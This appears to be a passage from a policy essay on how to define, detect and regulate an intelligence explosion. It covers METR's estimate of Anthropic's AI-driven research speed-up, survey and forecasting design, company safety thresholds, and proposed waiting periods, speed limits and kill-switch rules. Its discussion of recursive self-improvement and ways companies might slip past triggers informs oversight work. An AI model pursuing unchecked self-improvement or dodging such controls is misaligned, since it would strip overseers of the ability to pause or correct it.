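METR's time-horizon trend supports different conclusions depending on the baseline. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence because it draws on unreleased models, training records, staffing data and about 15 interviews. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.1 times the earlier rate, the models would gain only about five extra weeks of progress a year.

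According to thezvi, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change therefore depends largely on the unreleased models, which few people outside Anthropic can examine. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and that the doubling applies to "well specified tasks."

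That restriction matters because much AI research is not well specified. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Kapoor and colleagues' test of open-ended research, in which the agents' papers were rejected. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google are also much shorter than the usual charts suggest.

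Together, these findings are good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research program alone, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving. If models had gone from hopeless to nearly useful at designing evaluations within a year, METR's staff would still have found none of their designs useful. Progress on such tasks may go unnoticed until it is well advanced.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

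METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up in the fall of 2026. Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR dates the change of pace to October 2025, so AI may not have been the main cause of the initial acceleration. Someone who defines an intelligence explosion by its cause should therefore date its start later than October 2025, if they conclude that one has begun at all.

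The work AI does under high-level supervision cannot easily account for the whole speedup. If Claude's 26 percent of the research took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), but METR's estimates imply that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. AI that helps people with their own work could account for the difference. This fits The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports that people remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant.

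In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. The overall speed-up could still be much smaller. If 45 percent of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes only 1.7 times as fast. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Toner and colleagues also mention a study in which AI tools sometimes slowed software developers down.

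Because of this uncertainty, people already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold it set for itself. According to Rodriguez, the company said in August that its models had not reached the point of making two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Outsiders can't settle the matter because of Anthropic's redactions, which McCandlish defends as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving competitors a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

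### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

A self-sustaining speed-up requires the pace of progress to keep rising because of AI's own contribution. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress after October 2025 was about twice the pace before it, but a single speed-up followed by a steady pace would give the same ratio. Distinguishing a feedback loop from a single improvement would require at least one further rise, caused mainly by AI. Even then, the growing supply of chips would complicate the answer, and Tadepalli's estimates for a software-only explosion are very close to the threshold.

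METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is encouraging for those who expect an explosion, but Toner and colleagues point out that there may be a bottleneck that has not begun to matter yet.

The 2026 figures do not settle the argument, because a doubled pace of research is consistent with each of the main models of automation from the CSET workshop. In an explosion, doubling is an early stage. If people must keep doing half of the original work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2, so doubling would be the end of the acceleration. In the "expanding pie" model, research can also double in speed while people find new work that only they can do. A measured speed-up of 4 would rule out a ceiling of 2, but not a ceiling of 10.

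Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI advances through four levels of research work, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Later evidence about ideas is mixed, since Claude got better at choosing next steps but AI models failed to design useful evaluations. OpenAI's agents did little high-level planning. Progress through the lower levels is well established, but data about the highest ones may become available only shortly before full automation.

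### How late an observer might notice

Li and colleagues also used their model of randomly timed improvements to calculate how much evidence an observer would need, under very favorable conditions, to distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth. Under steady exponential growth, the average wait between improvements stays the same, while in an explosion it keeps getting shorter. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to choose between the two explanations, with at most a 5 percent chance of error whichever is true.

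If each improvement is 10 percent and the exponent is 0.39, which is λ − β from the estimates by Chan, Winter and colleagues, then each improvement multiplies the rate at which improvements arrive by 1.1^0.39, or about 1.038. At the start, improvements arrive about every 19 days on average. After 30 of them, the average wait falls to about six days, whereas under steady growth it would still be 19.

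Chance can easily hide a change of 3.8 percent, so a few early waits reveal almost nothing. Later waits are more informative because the two explanations have moved further apart. For small improvements, Li and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number needed:

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises the rate, which is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372. The formula gives 28.6, or about 29 improvements. The exact calculation gives 30, because 29 still leave a 5.4 percent chance of error. Either way, the observer has to wait about 11 months on average, in a run where the model reaches infinity after an average of 17 months.

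The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements:

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average wait for that many | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer who sees many small steps can recognize acceleration fairly early, but one who sees only a few large jumps may not recognize it until almost the end. Real observers are closer to the second case, because each new model combines many improvements and outsiders see only the finished model. They also don't know the true baseline. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that observers who don't know the baseline would need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10 percent case, that would mean about 46 improvements and a wait of 14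 months.

The model is an illustration, and Li and colleagues say its numbers are not forecasts of AI development. In their test, the acceleration begins with the first observation. An observer with access to a company's internal records might also do better than one who only times improvements. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to treat the lack of proof in 2026 as strong evidence that no explosion has begun.

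### The economy as a test

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that very cheap computing would transform growth only if it could easily replace other goods and other inputs to production. If it could, spending on information technology should take up a rising share of the economy even as its price falls, productivity growth should accelerate, and owners of capital should receive a growing share of income. Some of the data moved in that direction, but too slowly, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

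His tests used data from before the current AI boom. More recently, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Suppose one company starts with sales of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined sales grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

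Economic statistics may also show an intelligence explosion very late. If AI revenue started at $50 billion a year in a world economy of $120 trillion, grew eightfold every year and replaced no other spending, it would add 0.3 percent to world output in the first year, 2.3 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third. Economic growth could therefore look ordinary two years before it approached Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent a year, although AI revenue could hardly grow that fast for three years from such a base, and AI would certainly replace some other spending.

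### Verdicts on the present evidence

These verdicts apply to the evidence of early December 2026. "Unknown" means that the available measurements cannot distinguish the rival explanations.

| Definition | Has it begun or happened? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI to help make better AI | Yes, for years | AI now writes most of Anthropic's code |
| AI that builds its successor fully autonomously | No | People still set priorities and steer many tasks |
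| A rapid rise in capability caused by machines improving the process that makes them capable | Probably, at Anthropic, if a doubled pace counts as rapid | METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but much of its evidence is secret |
| Years of progress in months or less | No, on the central estimate | Anthropic made about two years of progress in a full year |
| Three years of progress in one | Probably not | Only the top of METR's range reaches 3 |
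| Acceleration that sustains itself with chips held fixed | Unknown | METR has measured one change of pace, while the supply of chips kept growing |
| Good's explosion of 1965, which starts with an ultraintelligent machine | No | AI still does worse than people on some tasks that require judgment |
| Superintelligence | No | AI's strength in mathematics and coding does not extend to nearly all intellectual work |
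| A future that nobody can predict | No | Forecasts have been too low, but not worthless |
| A break in human life, as in Ulam and Kurzweil | No | Daily life has changed, but not beyond recognition |
| Economic growth above 20 percent a year | No | World output still grows by only a few percent a year |
| Infinite capability at a definite date | No | The infinity belongs to the equations, and nobody could observe it |

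## Writing the definition into surveys, forecasts and rules

A definition of an intelligence explosion has practical consequences when someone uses it to survey researchers, settle a forecast or restrict a company. If it describes an event, it can be written as a yes-or-no question or a trigger, such as a rule that a company must stop training once its AI reaches a certain level. A change can be tracked with a quarterly index or given a speed limit. A scenario can be the basis for a contingency plan, in which officials decide in advance how they would respond. A hypothesis can only be used to ask people how likely they think it is to be true. Many misreadings come from treating one of these as another, for example by reporting researchers' opinion of an argument as their forecast of an event.

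### What researchers have said, and about what

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey on the subject. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked them to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then showed them an argument that some people have made. The argument is that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development," better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in under five years the resulting loop could make such progress more than ten times as fast. AI Impacts asked how likely they found this argument "to be broadly correct."

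The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)," the same as in the 2022 and 2016 surveys. This does not mean that researchers saw an even chance of an intelligence explosion. The argument requires only that the loop "could" make progress ten times as fast, so someone who put the chance of that at 20 percent might still call the argument broadly correct. It also assumes that AI does nearly all research, which a respondent might not expect for decades. It concerns technological progress in general, so a respondent who expected AI to improve enormously while factories and clinical trials slowed progress in other fields might have rejected it.

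Two other questions in the survey come closer to a forecast. Respondents estimated the chance of a dramatic rise in the worldwide pace of technological progress after machines reach human level, and the chance of AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions.

| Median answer, 2023 | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |
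| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These answers suggest that most researchers expected dramatic acceleration eventually, but not soon after machines reached human level. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. That reading is fair, but it combines answers about three different things.

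The same survey shows how much wording can matter even when the question is about an event. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but for every occupation they put the 50 percent date at 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify. Asking for a year instead of a probability also changed the answer. Researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance put machines that could do every task about 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied about 34 years.

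AI Impacts contacted roughly 20,000 researchers, but only 15 percent took part. Its *FAQ* argues that this did not bias the results much, partly because the invitation did not mention risk. The age of the data is a bigger problem, because respondents answered before AI wrote most of the code at leading AI companies. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the published paper only includes data up to 2023.

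For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) chose detailed interviews over a large sample. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

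Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was not random, and people who already work on the subject are probably more likely to agree to an hour-long interview about it, so the result does not show that 80 percent of AI researchers hold this view.

It also does not show that 20 participants expected an intelligence explosion. The interviewers defined the automation of AI research broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. Participants could consider such automation dangerous without expecting an explosion. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants voiced doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints such as limited computing power, so at least 11 of the 20 must have had such doubts (20 + 16 − 25). The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews,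 was that automated research would make every other risk from AI worse.

The paper also contains two versions of the definition of an intelligence explosion for participants. In one, AI builds better AI "faster and better than the last time," which results in "exponential growth." The other describes "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension." A participant who expected very fast progress that people could still follow might accept the first and reject the second. Both versions require the process to continue without human intervention past a certain point. A participant who answered "no" to either could therefore have doubted the speed, the autonomy or, in the second version, the claim that people wouldn't comprehend the growth.

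Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Participants at the companies described regular discussions of recursive self-improvement, which their leaders encouraged, while one academic said that raising such ideas could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." The groups may differ because company researchers see unreleased systems, because people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, or because the companies have investors to impress. The interviews can't separate these explanations, but they show that a survey's result could depend heavily on how many respondents come from each group.

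### Questions that someone has to settle

Unlike a survey question, a forecasting question needs a correct answer. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the forecasting website Metaculus has turned it into a yes-or-no question. The test is a good example because the quantity and both time windows are clear, and a forecaster does not need to know about AI companies' internal records.

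The wording also sets no deadline, and at 3 percent growth a year neither condition would ever be met. It doesn't specify a cause, so a rebound after a catastrophic war could count unless the detailed rules exclude it. The answer "no" would come too late to be useful, because forecasters who bet on it could collect only after the world economy had doubled in a single year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and forecasters, began in 2025 with scenarios instead. In the "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI is better than every human software engineer, finds new cancer cures on its own, does years' worth of research in days or weeks, and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance of matching reality best, and a "slow" one 28 percent. Those figures circulated, wrongly, as the chances that each scenario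 would come true.

Suppose that by 2030 AI does the research and the software engineering but has not cured any cancer or written a great novel. The rapid scenario would not have happened as described, but it might still be the best match. An expert could therefore give it a 23 percent chance of being the best match and only a 2 percent chance of happening as described. The institute agreed to correct the presentation. Even the best-match version needs someone to judge the outcome, since two people could look at the world of 2030 and choose different scenarios.

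Later rounds used narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round built around the idea that AI-driven AI research could cause an explosion of capabilities, with questions about AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and data center construction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a round that included METR's time horizon. Each of these questions has a numerical answer that can be checked within a year or two, but no single answer would show that an explosion was under way.

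Forecasters can also estimate the likelihood of an explosion separately from its consequences. People who disagree about the odds may agree about what would follow, or the reverse. In a pilot study with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) to predict AI's acceleration and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. With only 18 participants, the study is more useful as a design to copy than as a measure of opinion.

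### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks require them to take further precautions once a model crosses a set threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for automated AI research in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. In 2026, Anthropic was using a threshold of two years of AI progress in one year.

| Company | Threshold | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
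| OpenAI, "high" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | An event: a level of usefulness reached |
| OpenAI, "critical" | Either a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | An event, or a change with a cut-off |
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one | A change with a cut-off |
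| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | A change without a cut-off |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | An event: a level of ability reached |

OpenAI's "critical" threshold is the most carefully defined. It specifies a baseline (2024), a speed (five times the baseline) and a duration (several months), and it includes both an early sign and a late one. The early sign is a superhuman research scientist, which could exist before progress speeds up but is harder to measure because there is no agreed test for it. The late sign is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. By the time anyone could confirm it, the company would already have made more than a year of progress at the old pace.

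Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is the easiest to dispute, because "substantially" could mean 1.5 times or 5 times. Anthropic's threshold includes a number, but the company and outside reviewers still disagreed in 2026 about whether it had been crossed. A number helps only if everyone also accepts the index, the baseline and whoever decides whether the threshold has been crossed. In all these cases the company decides first, and it has a financial interest in the result.

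### Speed limits and waiting periods

A rule can apply directly to a change in AI capabilities, without anyone deciding whether an intelligence explosion has begun. In their GovAI paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, but they don't propose a number or a unit.

Such a limit is harder to obey than a speed limit on a road, because drivers can watch their speed continuously but a company finds out how capable a model is only after training it. Suppose the limit is one doubling of measured capability every six months, and after three months a company finishes a model three times as capable as its last. That is about 1.6 doublings, which the limit allows only after about nine and a half months. The company would have to leave the model unused for another six and a half months. The rule would restrict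 using the model more than creating it, and someone could still steal the finished model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the proposal could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Anthropic itself will start with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this over time and that it aims to keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

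A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. With a 60-day wait, AI could complete the loop of improving AI at most six times a year. That would rule out Solomonoff's ever-shorter doublings, and an inspector could check compliance from the dates in the company's computer logs. But a wait does not limit how much better each model is than the last. Six enormous improvements a year would comply, so a waiting period would not replace a limit on capability growth.

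The waits may also add up to less delay than their length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added them to the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Waits of 60 days delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and waits of 14 days delayed it by 37, because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, 60-day waits alone would provide only about a third of a year.

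The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the proposal is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that the critical stretch of self-improvement takes six generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter if research continued in the meantime. Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. Amodei calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and describes the wait as a "control rod" that keeps the process from running out of control. Häggström's calculation is a strong objection to the wait as a way to buy time, but a weaker one to the wait as a guaranteed period in which people can test each model before it works on the next one.

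Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities," a phrase that is also open to interpretation, so someone has to decide which models qualify. A company could avoid the wait by releasing ten small updates, each too minor to qualify, or by improving one model continually without ever declaring its training finished.

### Where the wording goes wrong

AI companies hold much of the evidence that would settle a question or set off a trigger. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. A question about the best public model could then resolve "no" even though the best private model had passed the threshold months earlier. GovAI notes that existing reporting laws either do not cover internal research use properly or do not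 list the indicators that companies must report. It recommends standard reports on matters such as how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. It also raises the possibility of placing auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants.

A definition with two conditions causes problems whether they are joined by "or" or "and." In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that covers systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," or capable enough to dominate humans. Because of the "or," the ban would cover a system that only matched people and could not dominate them, which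 is well below what most writers mean by superintelligence. The summary also leaves unclear which tasks count. AI already exceeds nearly everyone at mathematics but not at designing new AI tests, and a company's lawyers and a regulator would choose different examples. Replacing "or" with "and" would narrow the ban, but a company could then escape it if its system failed either condition.

A trigger can also come too late. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk." If research is moving at ten times its old pace and officials take three months to decide, the company makes what used to be two and a half years of progress in the meantime. One of Field and colleagues' participants warned that late red lines are useless when people need them, but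 that early ones could hold back useful work.

Making a trigger more precise does not always help. Another participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an explosion. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but companies can train for the test, and a dangerous system might fail it. A broad ban on AI that improves itself without human approval would apply even to ordinary software, which already makes small improvements to AI automatically. Participants were split on red lines, but almost all favored more transparency. Favoring transparency makes sense if people expect to need someone to weigh several imperfect indicators.

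Some rules avoid the problem by requiring preparation. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, whether or not an explosion has begun. The emergency plans and war games that GovAI and the paper recommend can also work with a loose definition, and the paper leaves a precise one to future work.

### Rewriting "the singularity will happen by 2030"

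The claim "the singularity will happen by 2030" can't be tested without a definition of "singularity". It could mean Kurzweil's transformation of human life, in which case the test has to measure how people live, or an intelligence explosion driven by software, which requires measuring progress in AI. The versions below use the second meaning and set the deadline at December 31, 2029, because "by 2030" could include or exclude 2030 itself.

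METR's time horizon would probably not remain a usable measure for that long. If it went on doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach about 17 years of full-time work by the end of 2029, and nobody could pay people to complete enough tasks of that length. A more practical measure is training efficiency, the computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. GovAI's paper uses an estimate that better software halves this amount about every 4.5 months. At that pace, three years bring eight halvings, a 256-fold reduction, compared with about 6.3-fold in an ordinary year.

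| | Event question | Change measure | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level | The same, expressed as a speed | The same, falling 256-fold in a year |
| Cause | Better software, with a separate question about AI's share | Better software, with an estimate of AI's share alongside | AI takes over all software research at one company, which gets no new chips |
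| Baseline | One halving every 4.5 months | The same, set equal to 1 | The same |
| Window | Any 12 months ending by December 31, 2029 | The previous 12 months, updated every quarter | January to December 2028 |
| Judge | An evaluator with access to company records, named in advance, who decides by June 30, 2030 | The same evaluator, using the same method each time | Experts who check the assumptions, and an official with the power to activate the plan |

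As an event question, the sentence becomes: "Within some 12-month period ending by December 31, 2029, will better software cut the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level by a factor of at least 256?" If the answer is yes, the follow-up question is "Did AI's own research account for more than half of the speed-up?" Because the questions are separate, a "no" to the first can only mean that progress was too slow. Forecasters can give a probability for each and multiply the two to get the chance of an explosion under this definition.

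The change measure is the number of halvings in the past year divided by 2.67, the number in an ordinary year. Four halvings would give 1.5, or a year and a half of ordinary progress in one year. The original sentence becomes a prediction that the measure will reach 3. People can learn from the measure long before that, for example by watching whether it rises from 1.5 to 2 or falls back. A government could also set a legal limit on it. A limit of 2 would allow progress by a factor of about 40 a year.

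Both versions measure efficiency, so someone who cares mainly about what AI can do should substitute a measure of capability and keep the rest of the design. The 4.5-month baseline is an estimate, so the judge should fix it before the question opens and keep it even if later research revises the estimate.

The scenario version describes a possible event without predicting it: "Suppose that in January 2028 AI takes over all software research at one company, and that by December the company has made three years of progress without new chips." Officials can then work out who would know by March, who could order a pause, and what other countries would do if they found out. They might decide to require monthly reports from the evaluator once the measure passes 1.5, to make every new model wait 60 days once the measure passes 2, and to give themselves the power to pause particular research projects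 at 3. The plan would still be useful if the acceleration came in 2031 or stalled at 2.
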